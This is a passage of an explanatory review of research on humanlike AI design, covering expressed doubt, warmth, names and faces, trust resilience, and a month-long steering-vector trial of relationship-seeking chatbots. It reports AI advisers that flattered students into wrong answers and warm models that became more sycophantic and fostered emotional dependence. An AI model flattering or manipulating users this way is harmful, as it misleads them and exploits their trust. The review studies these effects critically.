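Kim and colleagues had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". In the third, none of the answers expressed doubt.

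Few participants could have answered the questions unaided, so the researchers didn't ask for an initial answer. Instead, they used the group without AI to estimate that people would have arrived at the system's answer 58% of the time anyway. People who saw answers that expressed no doubt agreed with the system 81% of the time. Expressing doubt in the first person lowered this to 75% and raised the share of questions participants answered correctly from 64% to 73%.

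Most of the improvement came from questions that the system got wrong:

| Questions the system answered wrongly | Participants who gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No AI | 35% |
| AI, no doubt in any answer | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 52% |

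Access to the system nearly doubled the rate of wrong answers on these questions, and neither kind of doubt brought it back to the rate without AI. First-person doubt, but not impersonal doubt, also seems to have made people warier of answers that expressed no doubt. This breakdown was exploratory, however. In the main analysis, first-person doubt reduced agreement significantly and impersonal doubt did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that expressing doubt works than that first-person wording is what makes it work.

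*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All three phrases use the first person, so the differences come from how confident the system sounds.

In Kim's experiment, the system's first-person expressions of doubt lowered participants' reported confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5, and their desire to use it from 3.25 to 2.91. Their belief that the system itself was trustworthy barely differed, at 3.90 without doubt and 3.86 with it, and they did not find the system more humanlike when it expressed doubt. Participants also overstated how often they checked sources. In the raw figures for the three AI groups, they said they had read the linked sources for 64% to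 72% of questions but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%, though some may have counted reading a link's title.

Microsoft now includes first-person expressions of doubt among its examples of how to design AI products. It warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and says developers should test them on actual users. The experiment took place in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and people who have used chatbots for years may respond to "I'm not sure" differently.

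### Names, faces and tone in financial advice

Maya has a name, a face and a friendly manner, so comparing her only with the plain box cannot show which of these matters. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) varied the three separately. In the experiment, 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly, chatty style or a distant, procedural one, making eight versions in all.

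Style increased how humanlike the adviser seemed the most, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, which was borderline, and the name added only 0.01. None of the three significantly changed participants' trust in the adviser's competence or their sense that it cared about them.

The paper nonetheless concludes that anthropomorphism increases trust and thereby makes an investment seem less risky. The evidence for this is that people who saw the adviser as more humanlike also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for the feeling that it cared. But the researchers randomly assigned only the design, not how humanlike people found it, so the correlations may arise because trusting people give higher ratings for everything.

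However, the designs changed perceptions so little that the experiment might have missed a real effect on trust. Perceived humanlikeness differed by 0.35 standard deviations between the most and least humanlike versions. If perception causes trust as strongly as the correlation of 0.59 suggests, the feeling of being cared for should have risen by about 0.21 standard deviations. With roughly 157 people per version, a difference had to reach about 0.22 to be significant. The experiment therefore had slightly less than an even chance of detecting the effect, and its result leaves the question open. It also did not measure reliance, because nobody invested anything.

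*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports evidence on names that is less discouraging for designers. The study it describes also measured stated willingness. People were far more willing to take financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI, but they became more willing to trust the AI when it had a humanlike name.

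Such gaps are common in research on appearance. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of trust and the "uncanny valley", the unease people may feel when a machine looks almost human. Most of the studies used still images or imagined scenarios, and most measured trust by questionnaire. Kulms and Kopp's 2019 experiment is one of the few that measured both reported trust and the use of advice. It found that a more human appearance raised reported trust but not the use of advice.

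### Warmth and emotional language

Among humanlike cues, recent work comes closest to finding over-reliance with warmth. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information using a warm or a less warm chatbot that gave some wrong answers. They agreed with wrong answers significantly more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth did not change whether they checked answers, and it did not significantly affect their overall accuracy.

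These results are compatible. Warmth also seemed to increase agreement with correct answers, though not significantly. A chatbot that makes people agree more with everything will help them when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out in the overall score. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the over-reliance. The over-reliance would also do more harm where errors have serious consequences, even if they are rare.

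Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they described their experience, and they disagreed about whether it made the chatbot more credible. *The Decision to Verify* concludes that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That's possible, but people leave a lot out of open-ended answers, so the researchers would have had to ask about warmth directly to be sure. The study also cites a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users felt more emotional trust in warm models even though those models gave them worse guidance.

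Questionnaire results also indicate that warmth matters. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 conversations and found that warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone else is thinking, predicted how much users trusted a model, how close they felt to it and how useful they found it. Competence also predicted trust but not anthropomorphism, so people evidently don't need to see a model as humanlike to trust it.

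However, a more engaging adviser does not always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate after chatting with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. The AI advisers offered more facts and gave their opinions more often. Participants thought better of advisers who agreed with them, whether human or AI, and rated them as less manipulative. The AI and human advisers recommended nearly the same sum, about £37 and £36 respectively. All three groups donated similar amounts, so the advice had no detectable effect that a warmer manner could have strengthened. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour than of warmth being harmless.

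### Starting differences

A single-session experiment with random assignment can show that users initially depend more on one design than another, or that any such difference is small. It cannot show whether the designs differ in how fast dependence grows or in the level it eventually reaches, because dependence at first contact reflects both.

A finding of no difference is no more conclusive. In the trust model described earlier, users' first impressions fade with experience, while a cue that makes them more forgiving of mistakes permanently raises their trust. People who talk with a chatbot about food for four minutes see few mistakes, so a humanlike design that makes them more forgiving could have no effect on the first day and a large one after a month. The extra messages people sent to the humanlike chatbot could stop once its manner became familiar, or they could be the start of a habit.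 To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to give people advice repeatedly and let some of it be wrong.

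## Experiments in which the AI's advice gets worse

When an AI adviser starts out reliable and then makes more and more mistakes, users have good reason to stop relying on it. If a human face or a friendly manner makes them slower to stop, a humanlike design could leave them more dependent than a plain one, even if users came to trust both equally fast. Researchers call this resistance to losing trust "trust resilience".

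The idea comes mainly from *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar (a computer-generated character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, and greater uncertainty increased this difference. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, such as by apologising for a mistake, most of the difference disappeared.

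The comparison between the avatar and the computer matters most to a designer. People may reasonably judge a human's mistakes differently, since a person who is careless on one question can be fine on the next, while a faulty program may well stay faulty. The trust repair result is also useful, because even a plain text box can display an apology. If an apology removes most of the avatar's advantage, the resilience of trust may depend more on what an adviser does after an error than on how it looks.

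### Updating trust after each answer

Guo and Yang model trust as credit divided by the sum of credit and blame. A humanlike cue could keep trust high by making the user's starting totals of credit and blame more favorable, or by reducing how much blame each error adds.

Suppose a customer of the pharmacy's plain assistant starts with 3 points of credit and 2 of blame. Her trust is the credit divided by the sum of credit and blame, so it starts at 3/5, or 0.60. Each right answer adds 1 point of credit, and each wrong answer adds 2 points of blame. The assistant gives her 24 answers in four batches of six, and its accuracy falls from batch to batch. All six answers in the first batch are right, which gives her 9 points of credit and 2 of blame and raises her trust to 9/11, or 0.82. The second batch has four right answers and two wrong ones, which adds 4 points to both credit and blame and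 lowers her trust to 13/19, or 0.68.

Two of Maya's customers get the same 24 answers. Maya's greeting gives the first customer a better impression, so he starts with 4 points of credit and 1 of blame. The second customer starts at 0.60, but Maya's manner makes this customer more forgiving, so each wrong answer adds only 1 to the blame.

| Trust after each batch | Plain assistant | Maya, better first impression | Maya, errors count for less |
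|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6 right | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 6 wrong | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Only the forgiving customer shows trust resilience. The customer with the better first impression trusts Maya more throughout than the other customer trusts the plain assistant, but his trust falls further once the errors begin, until the two are nearly equal. An adviser can also lose less trust because people trusted it less to begin with. To show that trust is resilient, researchers need to compare advisers that people trust equally before the first mistake, or adjust for the difference.

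The example also assumes that customers notice every error. An error that nobody notices adds nothing to the blame, and might even add to the credit. This could be why uncertainty increased the effect in *Almost Human*, since people who can't tell whether an answer is wrong must rely mostly on their opinion of the adviser.

### An attempt to repeat the result

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) repeated the test with a vocabulary task in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they first guessed alone, then saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer, so the study recorded behaviour as well as stated trust. Everyone worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. Some participants first watched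 a video that introduced the agents.

Trust declined differently for different agents, but the researchers found little evidence that any of them was resilient.

The study may have been too small to find the effect. If the 96 words were spread evenly, each participant saw only six for each agent at each level of reliability. With 60 people, even a simple comparison of two agents has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.37 standard deviations or larger. A difference in how fast trust falls is harder to measure than a difference in average trust. Having each participant work with all four agents could also have hidden the effect. If participants worked with one agent after another, they would have learned from the first agent's decline what to expect from the rest.

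Other features of the design should have made the effect easier to find. Guessing foreign words involves plenty of uncertainty, and uncertainty had magnified resilience in the 2016 experiments. Seeing all four agents should also have made their differences more obvious. In Carter, Loft and Visser's (2023) *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, people who saw only a humanoid avatar and people who saw only a camera lens rated them as equally humanlike, but 17 other people who saw both rated the avatar as much more humanlike.

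Familiarity with smart speakers and chatbots may also have weakened the effect by 2024, as Heyselaar suggested for politeness towards computers. Neither study tested this, and the original effect may instead have been smaller or less general than it first appeared.

### A humanlike face on an unreliable adviser

The main experiment by Carter and colleagues kept the adviser's reliability at 50%, so it tested whether a humanlike appearance helps an adviser that is often wrong. Ninety-three students classified 96 ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system called SAM, and learned the right answer after each one. SAM appeared as the avatar or the camera lens. It spoke in a monotone, with a rising or falling tone chosen at random, or with a rising tone that marked the wrong part of its answer.

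The avatar made no detectable difference to students' reported trust or to how well they told SAM's good advice from its bad advice. Students with the informative voice scored 4.54 on a measure of this ability, where higher is better, compared with 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random tone. Both varied voices seemed more humanlike than the monotone, but only the informative one helped students decide when to rely on SAM.

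Carter and colleagues argue that a humanlike appearance may raise expectations at first, but that experience soon corrects them. The experiment gives this theory only modest support, because students who saw the avatar didn't find SAM more humanlike. The informative voice also had an unrealistic advantage because it flagged every error. A real system that could detect exactly where it was wrong could just correct the answer.

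### Trust that starts lower

Starting levels of trust are a problem in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022). People did mental arithmetic or judged the emotions in photographs of faces, with a partner presented as an AI, a social robot or a human. The partner gave 12 right answers, then 12 wrong, then 12 right. The analysis covered 156 people, who rated their trust before the task and after every four problems.

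When the errors began, trust apparently fell further for the AI than for the human. This may be only because trust in the AI started higher, rather than because trust in the human partner was more resilient. People had trusted the AI more during the first 12 problems, and trust levels did not differ significantly after that. The result for the robot, the condition closest to a humanlike design, was between the other two.

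### An expressive robot that starts making mistakes

Ewart de Visser and Frank Krueger worked on both *Almost Human* and a later study that suggests the opposite, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026). In the later study, 50 men talked face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, and spoke the same words to the others while motionless. After two rounds without errors, Pepper began interrupting, making irrelevant remarks and defending its suggestions with illogical reasons.

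Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that these errors cut the robot's influence on people's decisions by more than half. Accounts differ on what expressiveness added. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further when Pepper was expressive. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the body of *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* than in its title, writing that errors damaged trust and influence in both groups and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded.

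The researchers found a chain of associations from brain activity, through the hormone oxytocin and lower trust, to less influence, but only with the expressive robot. They interpret this as people treating the robot's errors as social offences instead of technical faults. In the updating example, each error would then add more to the blame. But the analysis of the chain was exploratory, and each group had only about 25 men.

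The experiment is therefore better evidence that expressiveness failed to protect the robot than that it made matters worse. The robot's errors were also mostly bad manners, and the tasks, such as ranking paintings, were largely matters of taste. A nodding robot that interrupts people may annoy them in a way that a friendly chatbot that gets a fact wrong does not. Ayaz and colleagues still want to test whether an apology would repair the damage.

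### Language models that are wrong repeatedly

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, whether or not it was correct. The model was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

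In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, they adopted the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. A second experiment left out this feedback, and the rates barely differed (90%, 88% and 89%), even though these students rated the models that had made errors as wrong more often than the one that had not.

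In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was over-reliance. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer as correct.

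| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Jones and colleagues did not vary the model's name, warmth or personality, so their closest test of a humanlike cue was the comparison between conversation and hints. Conversation raised over-reliance from 17% to 42% overall, but it did not clearly make students more tolerant of an adviser's bad record. Among students who received feedback, a bad record was associated with about 70% fewer switches in conversation and about 75% fewer with hints, and the difference was not significant. Unlike hints, conversation also supplied arguments, so its greater influence may have had little to do with seeming human. Across the experiments,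 flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, but the researchers did not assign advisers to flatter or not.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. On the last question, participants adopted the model's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Past errors seem to have reduced reliance on the humans much less, as *Almost Human* would predict. But participants also relied on the humans less from the start. When an adviser disagreed with them on the first question, they adopted a human's answer 50% of the time and the model's 83% of the time.

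Seeing the adviser as human doesn't explain the result either. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those who talked to a person thought it was an AI. Whether participants believed the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference to how often they took the advice.

Humanlike design could plausibly slow the loss of trust, but this is not established. *Almost Human* supports it, the closest replication found little sign of it, and the experiment with Pepper suggests that some humanlike cues may speed up the loss. A better test would give the same language model a plain and a humanlike presentation, match users' initial reliance on the two, and then let the advice get worse. It should include a group that never learns the right answers, since people who review an AI's work often don't learn them either.

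## A month-long trial that varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship

Researchers have to keep people using the same AI for weeks to see whether a gap closes, holds or widens. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with about 2,000 British adults. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Some participants talked to a warm, "relationship-seeking" AI, which joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, gradually revealed more about itself and showed an interest in the user. Others talked to a cold, formal AI that avoided these behaviours.

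### How the researchers controlled warmth

Developers can make a chatbot warmer by giving it written instructions, but users can often override these by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable ideas or traits. For example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found patterns for emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

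A steering vector is a list of numbers that captures one such pattern. Researchers add it to the model's own numbers at one layer while the model is writing:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's representation of the text, v is the steering vector, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly v acts. A positive λ makes the model warmer, a negative λ makes it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. To find v, the researchers had three language models write 5,510 test cases, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. They then adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold ones more probable. The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

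In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed little between −1 and 1, so the warm and cold versions were about equally capable. Simulated users also asked the model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. These requests barely changed its manner at settings of ±1.5, which were stronger than any in the trial, but they shifted the unsteered model by 4.2 points on a ten-point scale. Because the unsteered model was so sensitive to these requests, the main analysis leaves out zero and compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

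As a side effect, warmer settings made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. *The geometry of yes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar link between sycophancy and patterns for emotions such as happiness and love. The "warm" AI in this trial was therefore also somewhat flattering. Jones and colleagues linked flattery to persuasion, so it could explain part of any effect on reliance.

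### What the participants did

The main study had 2,026 participants, chosen to match the UK census. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomly assigned each person a topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates, and decided at random whether the model could see that person's earlier chats.

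A second study recruited 1,506 people from the same pool. Each had one conversation, again with a randomly chosen version of the model, and answered more questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so differences between the groups may not be due to the number of conversations.

The researchers paid a fixed wage and set the number of conversations. This kept most people in the trial, which avoided much of the bias that dropouts can cause. But it also removed the most obvious sign of dependence, because participants couldn't use the AI more if they grew attached to it or less if they got bored.

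### Liking fell while sadness at parting rose

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure people get from something, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but a gambler can stop enjoying the machines and still play them. To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. The main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each week when their conversations ended. The researchers call this separation distress, and it is the trial's closest measure of emotional dependence.

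All outcomes in the table are scored from 0 to 100, and each gap is the warm versions' score minus the cold versions' score.

| Outcome | Gap between warm and cold | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 11 in session 1, 4 in session 20 | Closing |
| Feeling understood by the AI | About 11.5 in week 1, about 9 in week 4 | Closing |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 on average, with no significant trend | Holding |
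| Sadness at parting | About 5 in week 1, about 7 in week 4 | Widening |
| Reliance | 2.7 on average | Unclear |

The weekly figures for sadness and feeling understood are estimates from the reported averages and trends. The warm settings have an average λ of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, a difference of 1.5. Sadness rose by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ, so the gap in sadness between warm and cold settings, which averaged 6.0 points, widened by about 0.9 points a week.

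The gap in engagingness narrowed during the trial. Ratings of the warm AI fell by 0.17 points a session as people got used to it (habituation), while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19 points a session. The rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. These rates come from straight lines fitted to the whole month. If the lines continued, they would meet about 12 sessions after the trial ended. But a straight line can't show whether the gap was already levelling off, so the warm AI may have kept a small permanent advantage.

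Participants did not find the warm AI more helpful than the cold one at any point in the month. They therefore seem to have become used to the AI's manner rather than its usefulness. Developers who train models on ratings from single conversations, as many do, will overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm manner a month later.

The clearest lasting difference was in how far participants saw the AI as a friend rather than a tool. On the whole they still considered it a tool, but those with the warm AI leaned further towards "friend". This gap did not change significantly between the first weekly measurement and the last, so it must have formed within the first week, possibly in the first conversation. This is good evidence that humanlike behaviour causes lasting anthropomorphism, though people can think of an AI as a friend without needing it.

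### Does the widening gap mean a higher ceiling?

The gap in sadness at parting was still widening after four weeks, which fits a higher ceiling, but a difference in speed could also produce this if people settle slowly enough. Suppose warmth doubles the speed k and leaves the ceiling A unchanged. The gap is then

A[exp(−kt) − exp(−2kt)]

which is largest when exp(−kt) equals one half, at t = 0.69/k. For the gap to be still growing on day 28, k would have to be below about 0.025 a day, and users of the cold AI would need about four months or more to come within 5% of their ceiling. Some of the volunteers in Lally's habit study were apparently that slow, so a speed difference remains possible, but a higher ceiling fits more easily.

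The timing of the rise is a bigger problem for either reading. Sadness increased mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. In earlier weeks, they knew they would talk to it again after each conversation. People with the warm AI may have grown steadily more attached to it, or they may have been more attached since the first week and felt it only when they were about to lose the AI. In the second case, the gap in attachment would have persisted throughout, and the weekly question would have been poor at detecting it.

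Even so, participants at least did not have to imagine losing the AI when they answered for the last time.

Kirk and colleagues describe the sadness as a marker of attachment, a word with a stricter meaning in psychology. Harvard's D3 institute lists four signs of attachment: staying close to someone, feeling distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. The trial's main measure covers one of these. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who found that the 12 studies they examined did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Julian De Freitas disagrees, and argues that users of AI companions show all four signs. His evidence includes studies of Replika users, who may have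 chosen the app because they wanted a bond. Participants in the trial did not choose their AI, so its results are better evidence of what the design does, but they show something milder than attachment in the full sense.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that growing sadness and fading novelty would also be normal in a healthy friendship, but point out that friends usually come to understand each other better. In the trial, the feeling of being understood declined for everyone, by 1.7 points a week on average, and declined faster with the warm AI. But people with the warm AI still felt more understood at the end than people with the cold one.

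### Reliance

Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm AI, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.033). The researchers measured reliance by asking people each week whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice, or used information it provided. Wanting to discuss problems with the AI is closer to emotional dependence than to reliance. All three measures are self-reports, and the trial did not test whether people followed the AI when it was wrong, so it provides no evidence about over-reliance.

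The conversation topic had an effect three times as large. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in week 1 to 10.1 in week 4. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since a debate about UK policy gives a person little advice to act on. But that would not obviously explain why the gap grew.

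Kirk and colleagues do not describe a trend over time for warmth. The 2.7 points could be the average of a gap that narrowed, held steady or widened during the trial, so it is unclear whether warmth made people come to rely on the AI sooner or made them rely on it more. The first measurement also came after a week, when a quickly formed habit could already have settled. The trial suggests that a warm manner slightly increases how much people say they rely on an AI, but leaves open whether the increase lasts.

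The trial may also provide some behavioural evidence. Every week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked with it about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and the researchers plan to publish these results separately. If the warm AI's influence on donations grew from week to week, that would be much better evidence about reliance than the questionnaire.

### Saying goodbye

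The trial included one behavioural test of attachment. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness at parting than the rest (66 points versus 36).

Saying goodbye was most common among people with a moderately warm AI. However, the planned comparison between the warm and cold versions found no significant difference (p = 0.389), because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these people were curious about how such a formal system would respond. Consistent with this, 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. But the researchers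 offered this explanation after seeing the result, and curiosity could also lead people to say goodbye to a warm AI.

In the single-conversation study, 28% of participants said goodbye, and the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on that rate. The higher rate after a month could reflect growing attachment or just manners, since leaving without a word is ruder after twenty conversations than after one.

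### Twenty conversations against one

At the start and end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship, social contact or emotional support from an AI in future. After adjustment for their first answers, those with the warm AI scored 5.8 points higher than those with the cold AI, and those who discussed personal matters scored 7.4 points higher than those who discussed policy. Among people who had only one conversation, the effect of warmth a month later was 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

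This comparison is more reliable than the one between goodbye rates. Each study randomly assigned its participants to warm or cold versions, so each estimate of the effect of warmth is sound. Without the extra conversations, the estimates would differ only if people in the two studies responded differently to warmth, and nothing about the recruitment suggests that they did. Apparently, a month of warm conversations leaves people with a lasting wish for AI company but a single one does not, so the single-conversation study alone would have made warmth look harmless in this respect.

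Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, went further and said that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. The researchers set the schedule, so participants could not seek more companionship during the trial, but they said they were more likely to seek it later. Gausen also described self-reinforcing loops of attachment, based on a correlation between feeling sadder at parting and being more interested in future AI company. Loops might not be the cause of this correlation, since sociable or sentimental people might score high on both.

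Repeated exposure also changed what people believed about AI in general, while a single conversation did not. After a month, participants who used the warm AI rated AI assistants 11 points higher on *seeming* conscious than those who used the cold AI, and 5 points higher on actually being conscious, though most remained sceptical.

People wanted the warm AI more, but its warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on their social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warm AI than after talking to the cold one, but this difference shrank over the month. Participants who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy. A comparison with the single-conversation group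 suggests that the policy discussions helped somewhat and the personal ones neither helped nor harmed.

### Memory made little difference

Access to earlier chats did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful. It moved people's view of the AI towards "friend" by 3 points, about a fifth of the effect of warmth. This weak effect is surprising because memory is often considered one of the most important humanlike cues in companion products.

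Participants noticed the memory: 84% thought the model was personalised to them when it could see their history, compared with 33% when it could not. But even without memory, the warm AI seemed more personalised than the cold one, so adding memory may have made less difference. Participants also had little shared history with the AI, at most three or four hours of short chats over a month, whereas the people who grieved after a reset in Chen and colleagues' interviews had lost a relationship.

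### Moderate warmth had the strongest effect

The five settings allowed Kirk and colleagues to plot dose-response curves, which show how the effects changed with the amount of warmth. The curves rose and then fell, with the AI most engaging, and producing the most attachment and the most interest in future AI company, at a setting of 0.5. At 1, where it expressed more emotion and claimed more experiences, people liked it less and became less attached. The preliminary study makes it unlikely that this drop occurred because the strongest setting garbled the replies. The researchers compare the result to the uncanny valley and suggest that people resist an AI that oversteps what they expect of a machine. Because the trial tested only five settings, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

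Commercial models may be close to this peak. The researchers had another language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.27.

The "warm" group combines the most effective setting with one that put people off, so, because of this bend in the curve, its averages understate what moderate warmth can do. The "cold" group is colder than an ordinary assistant. The pharmacy's plain text box, which was not designed to be distant, is probably closer to the unsteered model than to either cold version. If the effects were proportional to λ, replacing the cold versions with a neutral one would halve the differences, to about 3 points for sadness at parting and 1.4 for reliance. The curves are not straight, so this is only a rough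 guide, but a developer who adds warmth to an ordinary assistant should expect smaller differences than the trial found.

The developer also can't tell which feature is responsible, because the steering vector changed humour, emotional language, self-disclosure and interest in the user together. The trial did not vary names, faces or voices.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking the AI and in sadness at parting, then grouped people by whether each trend went up or down. They did this because averages can't show whether the same people who enjoyed the AI less also wanted it more.

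| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers see signs of a dependency forming in the 23.4% of participants whose sadness rose while their liking fell. *When the market asks no price*, a later paper on chatbot use, cites this figure as direct support for its concerns about dependency. But the figure covers all participants, including those who spent the month discussing policy with a cold AI, so it does not measure the effect of humanlike design. It is also lower than the roughly 29% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. Liking and wanting tended to move together.

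For every 20 people who used a warm AI instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The published odds ratio of 1.32 implies rates of roughly 26% with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones. Judging by the p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from one extra case in 11 people to one in 150. The researchers also compared personal conversations with a warm AI to policy conversations with a cold one, and found one extra case for every 12 people. Personal conversations with a warm AI were the combination most like a companion app.

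The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so these extra cases don't necessarily mean that a larger share of users was affected. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 6 while their liking fell from 90 to 89 would count. Ratings of the warm AI also started higher and then fell on average, while ratings of the cold AI rose. So at least some of the extra cases probably come from novelty wearing off rather than from stronger wanting. To measure the share of users affected, researchers would need a threshold based on effects in daily life, such as losing sleep or neglecting friends.

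### Who responded most

Some groups reported stronger reactions whichever version they used. Compared with people who had rarely or never used AI, heavy users scored 11 points higher on both reliance and sadness at parting, and 20 points higher on interest in future AI companionship. Religious participants and those from ethnic minorities also reported more reliance. People with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging but expressed more interest in AI companionship later.

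A third of the participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Heavy AI users were about 15 times as likely to have done so as people who had rarely or never used AI. Researchers surveying existing users could easily mistake such differences between people for effects of design.

Epley and colleagues' theory predicts that humanlike cues will affect some users, such as lonely ones, much more than others. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether participants' characteristics changed the effects of warmth or of personal conversation, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Trials need far more people to detect such differences than to detect an average effect, so this one could have missed modest differences. But the results do not support the idea that a warm manner is a risk only for a small, identifiable group.

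## Other studies that followed users for weeks

Kirk and colleagues set their British participants' schedule and pay. Other studies that lasted weeks gave people more freedom and recorded choices that the British participants never had to make. None of these studies varied warmth as precisely, and most were much smaller.

### Text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice

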